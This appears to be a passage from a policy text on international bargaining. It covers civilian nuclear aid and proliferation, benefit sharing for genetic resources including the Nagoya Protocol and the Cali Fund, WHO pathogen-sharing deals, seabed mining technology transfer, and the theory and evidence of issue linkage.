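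Nuclear training and equipment can make it easier for a state to leave the NPT, whereas money spent on a refrigerator factory does not make it easier to leave the ozone treaty. In the earlier example of a pollution treaty, a state got 2 as a member and 7 outside, so it needed an inducement of 5. Suppose the inducement is technology, and after ten years the state's engineers have learned enough to raise the value of being outside from 7 to 9. The state now needs an inducement of 7 to stay, and giving it more technology may raise the inducement needed again.

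Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) tested whether civilian nuclear assistance contributes to the spread of nuclear weapons, using data on more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received assistance were more likely to start a weapons program and more likely to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they faced a military threat. Fuhrmann argues that civilian help supplies trained people and equipment that a weapons program can also use, so a government that feels threatened sees a bomb as cheaper and more achievable.

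The IAEA's own program may have had a similar effect. Brown and Kaplow's *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014) examined the agency's technical cooperation projects since 1972. It found that states that received help related to the nuclear fuel cycle (the steps from mining uranium to handling used fuel) were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. They describe the relationship as both substantial and statistically significant. The finding is not evidence that aid for medical uses, such as cancer clinics, carries the same risk.

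A government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for fuel-cycle help, so the ambition may come before the assistance. Statistical controls can only partly rule this out, since governments hide such ambitions. Only a couple of dozen states have ever seriously considered building nuclear weapons, so there are also few cases to study. Hymans reports that Philipp Bleek, who used a different statistical method, found no support for Fuhrmann's claim. In some of Bleek's models, states that received civilian help were less likely to acquire weapons. Bleek doubted that the help could be the cause and suspected a factor missing from the models.

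Hymans argues that training a country's scientists abroad could hinder its nuclear weapons program. Such a program needs talented scientists to spend years on secret work. Scientists with foreign training can take a better job abroad instead, or they can criticize the program at home, knowing that colleagues overseas will notice if the government punishes them.

Hymans tests the argument on Yugoslavia, where it should be hard to defend. Under Josip Broz Tito, Yugoslavia belonged to neither Cold War bloc, and both courted it with nuclear aid. The Soviet Union agreed in 1956 to build it a 6.5-megawatt research reactor and supplied the fuel without conditions. In 1960 the United States offered a smaller reactor and $150,000 of equipment for a laboratory to extract plutonium on an experimental scale. Norwegian engineers taught reprocessing to Yugoslav staff, who first extracted small quantities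 of plutonium in 1966.

In 1974 Tito ordered a nuclear weapons project, although Yugoslavia had recently joined the NPT. The project lasted until 1987 and made no real progress. By 1974 the country's nuclear program had been declining for years, and many of its ambitious young scientists had used foreign fellowships to begin careers elsewhere. Hymans concludes that the aid sped up the program's collapse, but acknowledges that bad management was the main cause.

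Yugoslavia shows that a country can receive reactors, training and plutonium technology and still fail to build a bomb. It is much weaker evidence that foreign nuclear aid generally reduces the risk of proliferation, since a better-run program might have kept the scientists Yugoslavia lost. The aid also did not secure restraint, because Yugoslavia tried to build a weapon after accepting the technology and joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

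Help with enrichment or reprocessing looks like a poor inducement, because it is most valuable to the states that suppliers have most reason to fear. Matthew Kroenig limits his warning to this kind of sensitive assistance. The evidence against supplying ordinary reactors is more disputed, and there is little evidence against helping with medicine and agriculture. However, a state that is seriously considering a bomb is unlikely to give it up in exchange for medical help such as radiation therapy.

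### Peaceful uses at the 2026 review conference

The NPT's members meet about every five years to review how the treaty is working. In New York in April and May 2026, they repeated their old disagreement over Article IV almost unchanged. In one committee session, Cameroon asked that any measure limiting access to peaceful technology be justified under the treaty and reviewed regularly by its members (United Nations, 2026, transcript), which would have given recipients some say over the suppliers' controls. Cameroon also wanted predictable funding for technical cooperation, with no conditions unrelated to safeguards.

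China supported developing countries' calls to remove excessive export controls, although it belongs to the suppliers' group. Canada, Norway and Japan defended the controls, arguing that they build the trust that makes nuclear trade possible. The United Kingdom wanted the conference to make clear that the NPT gives no standalone right to enrichment or reprocessing. Iran replied that the treaty sets no limit on how far a member may enrich uranium, and so does not prohibit enrichment to 60% in itself. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to less than 5%, while weapons typically use about 90%.

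Goodman warned before the conference that only text repeating the treaty's own words on these rights could win consensus. The members kept a section on peaceful uses in the final draft, but they never adopted the draft. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that a major obstacle was a sentence saying Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping a reference to Iran, and Iran refused to accept one. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the draft forward, and the conference became the third in a row to end without agreement.

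Iran also wanted the conference to condemn American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which were under IAEA safeguards. An earlier draft had included language on the attacks and detailed findings about Iran's violations, but the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) recounts that negotiators replaced both with the single disputed paragraph. The United States argued that Iran had broken the rules and had no civilian need for such highly enriched uranium. But other governments could also see that two nuclear-armed states had bombed a member's plants even though it had let inspectors into them. A state deciding whether to accept inspections in return for technology now has to consider whether those inspections will protect what it builds.

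## Promised shares in genetic resources and the seabed

Developing countries sought reactors from other states, but most of the world's wild plants and animals live in developing countries. In the early 1990s, many people expected drug and seed companies to make fortunes from these species, and negotiators of the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) offered developing countries a share of the profits. Ten years earlier, negotiators of the Law of the Sea Convention had promised developing states a part in mining the deep seabed. Such promises need little money at the start, but their value depends on what the resource later earns, and neither promise has earned developing countries much.

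### The exchange in the 1992 convention

Until then, governments had generally let foreigners collect seeds and wild plants for free. A 1983 undertaking at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization described plant genetic resources as "a heritage of mankind" that should be available without restriction. Developing countries complained that companies took the plants without paying and sold patented products back to them.

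The new convention recognized each state's sovereign right to decide who may use its genetic resources, meaning plants, animals and microbes whose inherited traits could be useful. In return, states with valuable species agreed to make access reasonably easy and accepted conservation duties, such as setting up protected areas. States whose companies use the material agreed to take measures to share research results and profits with the supplier. They also promised technology on favorable terms, though any transfer must respect patents. Developed countries separately agreed to pay developing members' extra costs of conservation.

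The convention entered into force in December 1993 and has 196 parties, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 16–19 February 2026* (2026). The United States is the only UN member that has not joined. This wide membership is weak evidence that profit sharing persuades states to join, because joining required little of them. Most of the conservation duties apply only "as far as possible and as appropriate", and developing members could expect aid. A state could also control access to its own plants without joining, much as it could develop nuclear energy without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The main gain from joining was that users' governments had a duty to share benefits, but few of them did much about it in the first 20 years.

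### From permit to checkpoint

Governments adopted the Nagoya Protocol in 2010 to fix this, and it took effect in 2014. It has more than 140 parties, and only members of the CBD can join.

Suppose a German cosmetics company wants to study a Kenyan shrub. It first needs Kenya's prior informed consent, meaning permission based on an honest account of what the company plans to do. A local community must also agree if it has established rights over the shrub or holds traditional knowledge about it that the company wants to use. The company then negotiates mutually agreed terms, a contract that settles royalties, joint research, ownership of patents and whether the company may pass the plant to others.

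Kenya next issues a permit and registers it in an international online database, where it serves as a certificate that the company obtained the shrub legally. The last step takes place in Germany. Every party must designate at least one checkpoint, an office that collects information on where users got their material. When a company receives research funding, and again in the final stage of developing a product, EU law requires it to declare that it followed the supplier's rules. National authorities can penalize companies that break the rules.

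The checkpoint gives a supplier some reach beyond its borders, but it mainly verifies permission. If the German company sells a successful cream and underpays its royalties, Kenya has to enforce the contract, possibly in a foreign court.

### What suppliers have received

Nobody has a reliable global total, because most of the contracts are confidential. The known payments are small.

By late 2025 countries had registered roughly 6,300 certificates. India had issued more than half of them, and only 34 countries had issued any. India had also distributed about 1.1 billion rupees (around $12 million) under its national benefit-sharing law. Most of this came from sales of red sanders, a valuable timber, rather than from laboratory discoveries.

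In 2019, South Africa's rooibos tea industry agreed to pay 1.5% of the price that farmers receive to the Khoi and San peoples, whose ancestors first used the plant. The first annual payment was 12.2 million rand, or about $700,000. This is one of the more successful agreements, and rooibos already had a large market.

Ethiopia did much worse with teff, its staple grain. In 2005 it gave a Dutch company access to teff varieties in return for royalties and a share of profits. By the time the company went bankrupt in 2009, Ethiopia had received about €4,000.

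A deal made before the convention inspired much of the early optimism. In 1991 the American drug company Merck paid INBio, a Costa Rican institute, about $1 million for two years of plant, insect and microbe samples, and promised royalties on any drug that resulted. No major drug resulted, and in 2015 INBio, short of money, handed its collections to the state.

### Why the returns were small

Very few samples lead to a product. Suppose 1 in 10,000 does, the product sells $100 million a year for ten years, and the supplying country gets 1% of sales. A successful sample then brings the country $10 million, so the average sample is worth $1,000. If sales begin after 12 years of development and the interest rate is 5%, the present value is about $430. A 5% royalty would raise it to only about $2,150. A company and a ministry can easily spend more than that on lawyers and officials before anyone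 collects a sample.

Species can also substitute for one another, so a company with hundreds of thousands of them to test rarely loses a drug because one is missing. In 1996 the economists David Simpson, Roger Sedjo and John Reid estimated that an additional hectare of forest in western Ecuador, which is exceptionally rich in plants, was worth at most about $21 to drug research. Gordon Rausser and Arthur Small replied in 2000 that scientists know where to look first, and valued a hectare in the same region at around $9,000. Christopher Costello and Michael Ward later found that most of this gap came from the numbers each side had assumed rather than the search method. Payments since then fit the lower estimate better.

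Companies have other ways to avoid negotiating. Many species grow in several countries, so a company can pick the country with the easiest rules. Botanic gardens and seed banks in rich countries hold large collections made before 1993, which the convention's benefit-sharing rules do not cover. By the 2000s several large drug companies had also cut back their research on natural products.

Computers have made the physical sample even less important. Scientists can read an organism's genetic code and store it as digital sequence information (John and Chandrashekar, 2026, *Why digital genetic data debate matters to India's farmers and researchers*). A company can download a sequence and have the gene made in a laboratory without visiting the country where the organism lives. In January 2020 Chinese scientists posted the genome of the new coronavirus online, and Moderna designed its vaccine within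 days. Governments disagree about whether the Nagoya Protocol covers such data. If it doesn't, a user can skip the permit, the contract and the checkpoint.

### The Cali Fund

Charging separately for every sequence would be unworkable, because a researcher may compare millions of them from all over the world. According to the UN's *Important agreement reached towards goal of making peace with nature* (2024), the CBD's members instead chose a common fund at a 2024 conference in Cali, Colombia, completing a plan from two years earlier. Companies in industries that depend on sequence data, such as drugs, cosmetics and plant breeding, should pay the fund 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue. Half of the money would go to indigenous peoples and local communities.

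The fund's designers had mentioned $1 billion a year, and Mongabay's *Indigenous leaders optimistic after resumed U.N. biodiversity conference in Rome* (2025) anticipated hundreds of millions. By October 2026, after about 20 months of operation, the fund had collected $7,085. The money came from two British firms, TierraViva AI and Prozomix, and a Belgian one, E-BIOM, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). Two other companies had pledged $3,571.

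The main reason is that payment is voluntary. A drug company with $10 billion in revenue would owe $10 million a year at the lower rate, while a competitor that paid nothing could use the same databases. Juliette Landry of the French think tank IDDRI made this point to the news agency AFP, in a report carried by The Straits Times. A policy adviser at the charity Plant-for-the-Planet said that no country had passed or was discussing a law to encourage contributions. Companies also worry about paying twice. The fund is supposed to give them certificates showing that they have paid, but a national authority might not accept these and could demand its own share. The drug industry's federation objects more broadly that the scheme overlaps with existing law and is based on a misunderstanding of how companies use the data.

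Governments discussed the fund again in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. According to the COP17 Presidency's *Ministerial Consultation on the Item 11-Digital Sequence Information on Genetic Resources (DSI)*, ministers still had to decide whether a company should pay on all its revenue or only on revenue from products that use sequence data. They also disagreed about whether to issue certificates and distribute money right away or refine the rules first.

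CBD's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, the compromise text drafted as a decision by the conference's president, reaffirmed that the two rates were only "indicative", supported temporary annual certificates and created a working group to report to the next conference. The fund's steering committee could pay out money before that conference only if the fund reached $150 million, about 21,000 times what it had collected. Governments approved all the major texts on October 31, and the next conference is in 2028, according to Carbon Brief's *Key outcomes agreed at the UN biodiversity conference in Yerevan* (2026).

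This is free riding among companies rather than states, and better certificates probably won't solve it. Governments could make payment compulsory at home, but any government that did so alone would put its own companies at a disadvantage.

### Indonesia's flu viruses

Suppliers got a better deal when users needed a physical sample and had only one convenient place to get it. For decades, countries had sent flu viruses free to a network of laboratories run by the World Health Organization (WHO), which passed them to vaccine makers. In early 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of the H5N1 bird flu. It had learned that an Australian company was using an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesians were unlikely to be able to afford.

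Indonesia had more human deaths from H5N1 than any other country, so scientists badly needed its viruses to track the disease. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, invoked the sovereign rights in the CBD to withhold them. Critics replied that a virus is hardly a resource a country conserves, and that withholding samples endangered everyone, including Indonesians. But refusing consent gave Indonesia bargaining power that years of complaints had not, and WHO's members began to negotiate.

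They finished in 2011 with the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. States agreed to quickly share flu viruses with pandemic potential. In return, a vaccine maker that receives these viruses from the network must sign a contract with WHO and choose at least two commitments from a list. It can, for example, donate at least 10% of the vaccine it makes in a pandemic, reserve at least 10% for WHO at an affordable price, or license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries. Companies that use the network also pay half of its running costs, and the $28 million they pay each year is almost 4,000 times what the Cali Fund raised in its first 20 months.

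The framework binds companies through contracts; it isn't a treaty and doesn't bind states. Companies sign because they want the viruses. Flu changes constantly, so last year's sample is a poor substitute for a new one, and there are few enough large vaccine makers that WHO can deal with each individually. For most wild plants, an old sample can stand in for a new one, and there are too many potential users to deal with individually.

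However, the largest promise is still untested, because the 2009 flu pandemic came before the framework. In the next one, a government may stop its factories from exporting vaccine even if their owners have signed contracts. The contracts also depend on manufacturers needing physical samples. A manufacturer that can work from a published sequence may not need to sign one.

### The pandemic agreement's missing annex

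After Covid-19 vaccines went first to rich countries, governments tried to extend the flu bargain to other diseases. In May 2025 WHO members adopted a legally binding Pandemic Agreement. Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would give WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of the vaccines, drugs and tests they produce for a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. But governments left the rules for the exchange to an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing, and the agreement cannot open for signature until they adopt the annex. It will then need 60 ratifications to take effect.

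Governments missed their first deadline, in May 2026. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that at a meeting that September they were still divided over which pathogens the system should cover and whether to leave out influenza, which already has its own framework. They also had to decide which laboratories and sequence databases would take part and who would oversee the system. Many developing countries want anyone who downloads a sequence to register and accept terms, because they have seen the results of free access with optional payment. Many developed countries and scientists fear that registration would slow research in an emergency.

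After two more weeks of talks in November, Brazil's ambassador, Tovar da Silva Nunes, reported considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Governments now aim to finish in time for the World Health Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

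The order of events favors developing countries more than it did in 1992. They joined the CBD first and then spent decades trying to turn a general promise into payments, whereas this time no country can join until the payment terms are settled. But the next pandemic may arrive before there is an agreement. The United States, home to several of the largest vaccine makers, left WHO in January 2026, so even a generous annex would not bind its government.

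### Seabed mining and compulsory technology transfer

In the 1970s, governments expected companies to begin mining potato-sized lumps of nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese from the deep ocean floor. Only a few industrial countries had the technology, and developing states feared that those countries would take everything. The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention therefore declared the seabed beyond national limits, and its minerals, the "common heritage of mankind".

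An International Seabed Authority would license the mining, and its own company, the Enterprise, would also mine on behalf of all members. A private company applying for a license had to survey an area big enough for two mines of equal estimated value. The Authority then chose one half to reserve for the Enterprise or for developing states. Since the applicant didn't know which half it would keep, it had no reason to make one worse than the other.

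The Enterprise would have sites but no equipment to mine them, so the drafters added compulsory technology transfer. Every contractor had to promise to supply the Enterprise with the technology it used on the seabed, on "fair and reasonable commercial terms", if the Enterprise could not buy an equivalent on the open market. Developing states that applied to mine a reserved site could claim the technology on the same basis. A contractor that used another firm's equipment had to get that firm's written assurance that it would also supply the technology, or stop using the equipment. The duty would end ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production.

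Compulsory technology transfer was one of the convention's main attractions for developing states, but for mining companies it meant helping a competitor that paid no comparable research costs and belonged to the organization that issued the licenses. In July 1982 President Reagan announced that the United States would not sign. He objected to compulsory technology transfer, to limits on seabed production, to what he considered too little American influence over decisions, and to the possibility that other members would later amend the mining rules without the Senate's consent. Britain and West Germany did not sign either.

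The convention reached its threshold of 60 ratifications in November 1993, almost all from developing countries. These countries would soon be responsible for a mining authority that had no miners and few members able to finance it. Metal prices had also fallen, commercial mining looked decades away, and the technology clause had little value left. The UN Secretary-General had started talks in 1990, and in July 1994 they produced an agreement that rewrote the seabed rules.

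Under the agreement, the technology provisions "shall not apply". The Enterprise and developing states must now look for technology on the open market or through joint ventures. If they can't get it, the Authority may ask contractors and their governments to cooperate, with protection for intellectual property. The agreement also abolished the production limits and the members' duty to finance the Enterprise's first mine. Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom had all joined by the end of 1997, and the convention now has about 170 parties.

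The backers had counted the clause as an inducement but had not counted what the states supplying the technology would lose. Suppose an industrial state gains 20 from the rest of the convention and loses 30 from the technology clause. Joining would leave it 10 worse off than staying out, so it refuses. Suppose also that the clause is worth 5 to each developing state, but only if the industrial state's companies mine under the convention. Once those companies stay away, the clause is worth nothing to the developing states.

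In 1994 industrial states still accepted the reserved sites and payments to the Authority at rates similar to those for mining on land. A company can treat a royalty as a cost of doing business, but it can't take back know-how once a competitor has it. The same distinction would matter to an AI agency choosing between sharing revenue and sharing models. By the end of 2025, though, nobody had mined the international seabed commercially, so developing states had received no mining profits under either the original terms or the 1994 ones.

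Removing the clause was not enough to bring in the United States. President Clinton signed the 1994 agreement and sent it and the convention to the Senate, which has never voted on them. Opponents still dislike paying royalties to an international body. The US government treats the convention's rules on navigation as customary law, so American ships already have much of what membership would offer. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining permits under a 1980 US law, without going through the Authority.

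The American objection to the biodiversity convention was similar. President George H. W. Bush refused to sign it in 1992 because he thought its terms on technology, patents and finance threatened the US biotechnology industry. Clinton signed it in 1993, but the Senate has never voted on it either. An American company that wants a plant from Kenya still needs Kenya's permission, but it faces no Nagoya checkpoint at home. The US government also runs GenBank, one of the three main public databases of genetic sequences, which is free for anyone to use.

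## How linking issues changes a bargain

The terms for seabed mining made the whole Law of the Sea Convention unacceptable to several industrial states. Combining issues can also make an agreement more acceptable, because a government may accept a loss on one issue if it gains more on another. Economists have worked out when this should happen, and researchers have looked for it in military alliances, farm trade and laboratory games.

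### Two deals that fail alone

In the earlier example, an upstream country might clean up a river if its downstream neighbor cut a tariff on the upstream country's fruit. The table shows what each country would gain or lose from each policy change, in millions of dollars a year.

| | Upstream country | Downstream country |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream cleans the river | −4 | +9 |
| Downstream cuts the tariff | +7 | −3 |
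| Both | +3 | +6 |

Separate negotiations on the river and the tariff would both fail, because each would require one country to accept a loss. If the countries settle them together, both gain. Russia may have made a similar exchange when it ratified the Kyoto Protocol and the European Union backed Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization.

Cash could achieve the same result. The downstream country would pay at least 4 for a clean river, and the upstream country at least 3 for a lower tariff. These payments would largely cancel out, and the linked deal makes both unnecessary. In *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, Tollison and Willett (1979) used the economics of exchange to argue that linkage lets governments complete more agreements that benefit everyone involved. In *The scope of international agreements*, a master's thesis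 reviewing this research, Vaaßen (2022) explains that when side payments aren't available, linkage can overcome disputes over who gains. Side payments are often unavailable because legislatures and voters may refuse to pay.

However, linkage is less precise than cash. If the tariff cut were worth only 3 to the upstream country, the package would leave it 1 worse off and it would refuse, even though the two countries together would still gain 5. The downstream country would have to add a small payment or link a third issue.

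Tollison and Willett also observed that in most of the highly publicized linkages of their time, a government seemed instead to be using its power in one area to get its way in another. For example, the downstream country might threaten to double its tariff unless its neighbor cleaned the river.

In *Negotiation arithmetic*, Sebenius (1983) showed that adding issues or parties can make an agreement possible where there was none, but can also destroy one that was within reach. In one of Sebenius's examples, the owner of a risky business can't find a price that a more cautious buyer will accept. Suppose the business is worth 100 on average and the owner would sell for 90, but the risk makes it worth only 80 to the buyer. If the buyer brings in three equally cautious partners, each of the four bears a quarter of the risk. In Sebenius's model, the cost of bearing risk grows with the square of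 a person's share, so the total cost of the risk falls from 20 to 5. The four partners can now pay up to 95, so the sale can go ahead.

### Negotiation, enforcement and participation

Vaaßen summarizes three types of linkage that the economist Giovanni Maggi distinguished in a 2016 survey. In negotiation linkage, governments bargain over several issues at once, as in the river example. In enforcement linkage, a state that breaks its promise on one issue faces punishment on another. In participation linkage, members of one agreement penalize states that stay out of another.

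Enforcement linkage can make a weak promise believable. Suppose the upstream country would gain 10 now by cheating on the river agreement and lose 8 in future cooperation, so it would cheat. Cheating on the trade agreement would gain it 5 and lose it 12, so it would comply with that one. If a breach of either agreement ends both, cheating on both gains 15 and loses 20, and the country complies with both. Linkage works here because the net loss of 7 from cheating on trade outweighs the net gain of 2 from cheating on the river agreement.

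That surplus may not exist, because governments may already have lowered tariffs as far as the threat of retaliation can sustain. Linking a river agreement to trade would then weaken cooperation on trade. In a 2005 model by Nuno Limão, also covered in Vaaßen's review, if governments value the two policies independently, linkage merely moves enforcement from one issue to the other. If the policies reinforce each other, linkage produces more cooperation overall.

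Participation linkage is the type that deals directly with free riding. Members of the ozone treaty used it when they restricted trade with non-members.

Maggi found that none of the three types of linkage helps if the issues do not affect each other and the countries have the same stakes in both. In the river example, linkage works only because one country cares more about fruit and the other more about clean water.

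### Why packages are rare

If linkage is so useful, governments should be combining issues all the time. In practice they negotiate most issues separately.

Linking issues can make an agreement harder to pass, partly because a broader agreement attracts more opponents. Imagine a legislature of 100 members in which 40 oppose a river clean-up and a different 40 oppose a tariff cut. Each measure would pass alone by 60 votes to 40. If everyone who dislikes either part votes against the package, it loses by 80 to 20. Tollison and Willett warned that linkage becomes difficult when many countries, or many interests within each country, have a stake in the result.

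Linking issues also makes bargaining harder. Henrik Horn and Petros Mavroidis point out that if two countries each have two options on an issue, negotiators must consider four combinations. Two issues in one agreement produce 16 combinations, and three produce 64. Trade officials may also know little about rivers, and environment officials may know little about tariffs. Maggi thought these difficulties were a plausible explanation but wanted evidence that they are large enough.

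It is also harder to leave only part of a package. Suppose that, after an election, a government finds that the trade half of an agreement is worth 10 to it but the environmental half costs it 12. Under separate agreements, it would leave only the environmental one. If it can't leave half a package, it will leave both, and its partner will lose the trade deal as well. But if the environmental half costs only 4, the package keeps the government in both. In a 2022 model by Ngo Van Long and colleagues, governments facing this kind of uncertainty should prefer separate agreements unless several conditions hold. Vaaßen extended the model to shocks that hit both countries at once, such as a worldwide turn against trade, and found linkage even less attractive.

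Other states may not believe a country that threatens to withhold a deal it would benefit from. The downstream country can credibly refuse to cut its tariff if it would lose 3 from the cut. But if it would instead gain 6 from freer trade, refusing would hurt it, so the upstream country can wait, expecting its neighbor to sign the trade deal anyway. To make the threat credible, the downstream government needs something that binds it, such as a rule that members must accept or reject the whole package.

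Countries that expect side payments or concessions on other issues have reason to bargain harder, or to send representatives who are reluctant to cooperate (Harstad 2024, *The Politics of Global Public Goods*).

### When the linked agreement loses members

Linking a public good to a club good is meant to bring more states into the public-good agreement, but it can drive states out of the club-good agreement. Carraro and Marchiori (2003), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, studied this trade-off in a model with identical countries and two possible agreements, one to protect the environment (the public good) and one to share research (the club good). They asked whether the countries would vote to combine the two.

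In one model that links an environmental agreement to a research agreement, the combined agreement never has more members than the research agreement would have alone. For example, out of ten countries, three might join the environmental agreement alone, all ten the research agreement alone, and seven the combined one. The seventh member stays only if the benefits of research cooperation outweigh what it would gain by dropping the environmental obligations. The three countries outside would gladly share research, but not if they also had to accept those obligations.

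Carraro and Marchiori assume that linkage needs a unanimous vote, and that each country votes for it only if the worst outcome with linkage beats the best outcome without it. Without linkage, a country usually does best by belonging to the research agreement and free riding on the environmental one. If free riding is worth 6 and research membership is worth 9, that country gets 15. Suppose each member of a combined agreement with seven members gets 8 from the larger environmental effort but only 6 from the smaller research effort, for a total of 14. The countries would then reject linkage, even though it would more than double the number protecting the environment. If research with seven members were still worth 8, the total would be 16 and they would accept linkage.

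This voting rule is extremely cautious, and Carraro and Marchiori note that majority voting makes linkage easier to adopt. Members may not lose from a smaller research group, because part of their benefit is an advantage over competitors outside it, which disappears once everyone has joined. But the gain on one issue may not exceed the loss on the other. Currarini and Marchiori later found in *Issue linkage* (2022) that linking independent issues does not necessarily raise overall welfare, and that the outcome depends heavily on whether members can almost completely exclude outsiders from the second issue's benefits.

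Making linkage compulsory can also undermine cooperation. Conconi and Perroni (2002), in *Issue linkage and issue tie-in in multilateral negotiations*, distinguish between countries choosing to trade concessions across issues and a rule that forbids them to cooperate on one issue without the other. In a model of three countries with trade and cross-border pollution, such a rule sometimes helped, mainly when the environmental stakes were small compared with the gains from trade. But it could also break up a worldwide agreement that would otherwise have held. If one country threatens to leave, the others can sometimes regroup into separate agreements that make leaving less attractive, and the rule prevents some of that regrouping. The risk was greatest when environmental compliance was expensive and outsiders could not gain much from partial agreements.

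### Trade offers in European alliance talks

It is hard to measure whether linkage works because treaty collections include only successful negotiations. Paul Poast addressed this problem in a dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, and two articles. Poast searched diplomatic histories for failed talks on military alliances and combined them with a database of signed alliances. The combined data cover 308 negotiations between 1815 and 1945 that involved at least one European power, of which 181 ended in agreement.

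A trade offer in alliance talks is clearly a linkage, since governments usually negotiate trade and defense separately. Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, compared alliance talks from 1860 to 1945 that included such an offer with otherwise similar talks that did not. A trade offer raised the chance of agreement by 36 percentage points.

The true effect is probably smaller. A signed treaty records its trade terms, but historians may not mention a trade offer made in failed talks, and such omissions make linkage look more successful than it was. When Poast allowed for them, the largest possible effect fell to 23 points. The estimate also rests on few cases, since only 12 of the 308 negotiations included a trade offer and another eight included an offer of aid. Governments may also have offered trade mostly to countries they already got along with, and the comparison can only partly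 correct for this.

Offering a concession on another issue helps only if the other side wants it. Trade offers did not help between 1815 and 1859, when European governments did not yet place much value on freer trade. In 1816, Spain wanted British help against rebellions in its colonies, but refused when Britain asked it to open those colonies to trade in return. Poast (2013), in *Issue linkage and international cooperation*, found that a trade offer lowered the chance of agreement by 51 points in this period, but warns that the sample is very small. Freer trade became an accepted tool of diplomacy only after Britain and France signed a major trade treaty in 1860.

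Poast also studied whether linked promises lasted in alliances with buffer states. These states are risky to defend because they lie between two hostile rivals. Those whose alliances included trade provisions suffered fewer invasions, and their allies broke the terms less often. Poast argues that if linkage works when a state's survival is at stake, it should work almost anywhere.

That argument does not settle the question for a global treaty. Most of these talks involved only a few governments, while a global treaty may need more than a hundred. An alliance is also a club good, because its members promise to defend only one another. Poast's results are therefore decent evidence that linkage can persuade a state that finds an agreement too burdensome, but weak evidence about whether it can persuade one that can enjoy the benefits without joining.

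### Farm trade and industrial exporters

Farm tariffs are hard to negotiate away because the farmers who would lose from imports are well organized, while other people have little reason to oppose the tariffs. Davis (2004), in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, examined American negotiations with Japan and the European Union over agriculture from 1970 to 1999, and found that both were more likely to open their farm markets when the negotiations formally tied agriculture to industrial goods.

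Davis combined a statistical comparison with case studies that trace how this happened. Japanese manufacturers can ignore talks that cover only food, but if the same package would also open foreign markets to manufactured goods, they stand to lose sales when farmers block it, so they have a reason to lobby for it. A broader agreement can therefore gain supporters as well as opponents. Davis also found that international institutions made the linkage more credible, because a government that has agreed to negotiate everything as one package can't easily drop the farm issue later.

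Poast points out that Davis inferred linkage from the setting of the negotiations instead of recording actual offers. Governments may also have chosen the broader setting when they were already prepared to make concessions. Still, the case studies make the explanation plausible. They suggest that a second issue linked to a global treaty should give powerful groups in the reluctant state something to gain. Japan and Europe had large export industries that could gain in this way, but a poor country may have none.

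### Tying trade to a public good in the laboratory

In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) tested participation linkage with 600 students at two German universities. The economist William Nordhaus had earlier suggested that countries could support climate cooperation by putting tariffs on outsiders, but he assumed that the outsiders would not retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg think a promise not to retaliate would not be credible. In their version, outsiders impose tariffs in return.

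The students played in groups of five, and each decided whether to contribute to a public good. When trade was separate from this decision, a player always earned 3 tokens more by not contributing. In the linked game, contributors traded freely only with other contributors, and non-contributors only with other non-contributors. Free trade with each partner was worth 3 tokens in some groups and 1 in others. The table shows what a player earned in the linked game.

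| Number of other players who contribute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade worth 3: player contributes | 2 | 7 | 12 | 17 | 22 |
| Trade worth 3: player does not | 17 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 13 |
| Trade worth 1: player contributes | 2 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| Trade worth 1: player does not | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |

When trade is valuable, contributing pays if at least three of the other four players contribute. When it is worth less, all four must. With *N* players, a saving *s* from free riding and a gain *b* from trade with each partner, contributing pays only if the number of others who contribute exceeds

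(*N* − 1)/2 + *s*/(2*b*)

Each state always wants more than half of the others to join before it does. In a treaty for 101 identical states, that means more than 50 others. A state that thinks the others are as likely to stay out as to join will therefore stay out, even though all of them would be better off if they all joined.

Each group first played five rounds without linkage. It then voted four times on whether to link the issues, and played five rounds after each vote. In half of the main groups, a single vote for linkage imposed it on everyone, and nobody had to contribute. In the other half, linkage needed three votes out of five when trade was valuable and four when it was not. Those who voted for it then had to contribute.

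When trade was valuable, 19 of the 20 groups under each voting rule tried linkage. It failed in four of the groups where one player could impose it, and in almost none where a majority had to agree. The difference was larger when trade was worth less. All 20 groups in which one player could impose linkage tried it, but it worked in fewer than half. Where four players had to agree, only 40% of groups linked the issues at the first vote, but 75% did by the last, and every player in those groups contributed in the final phase. Including the groups that never linked, players earned about 13 tokens a round in the final phase when four had to agree, and just under 12 when one could impose linkage.

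Early failure also tended to last. In 15 of the 18 cases where linkage failed after players could impose it individually, the group kept failing or gave up. Groups that were slow to agree could still succeed later.

A majority vote alone did not produce these results. In additional groups that voted by majority but left everyone free to break the deal, linkage did no better than when one player could impose it. The published version, *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements to the Supply of Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2022), concludes that linkage succeeds only if a majority both agrees to it and is committed to it. In a treaty, an entry-into-force threshold can provide the majority agreement.

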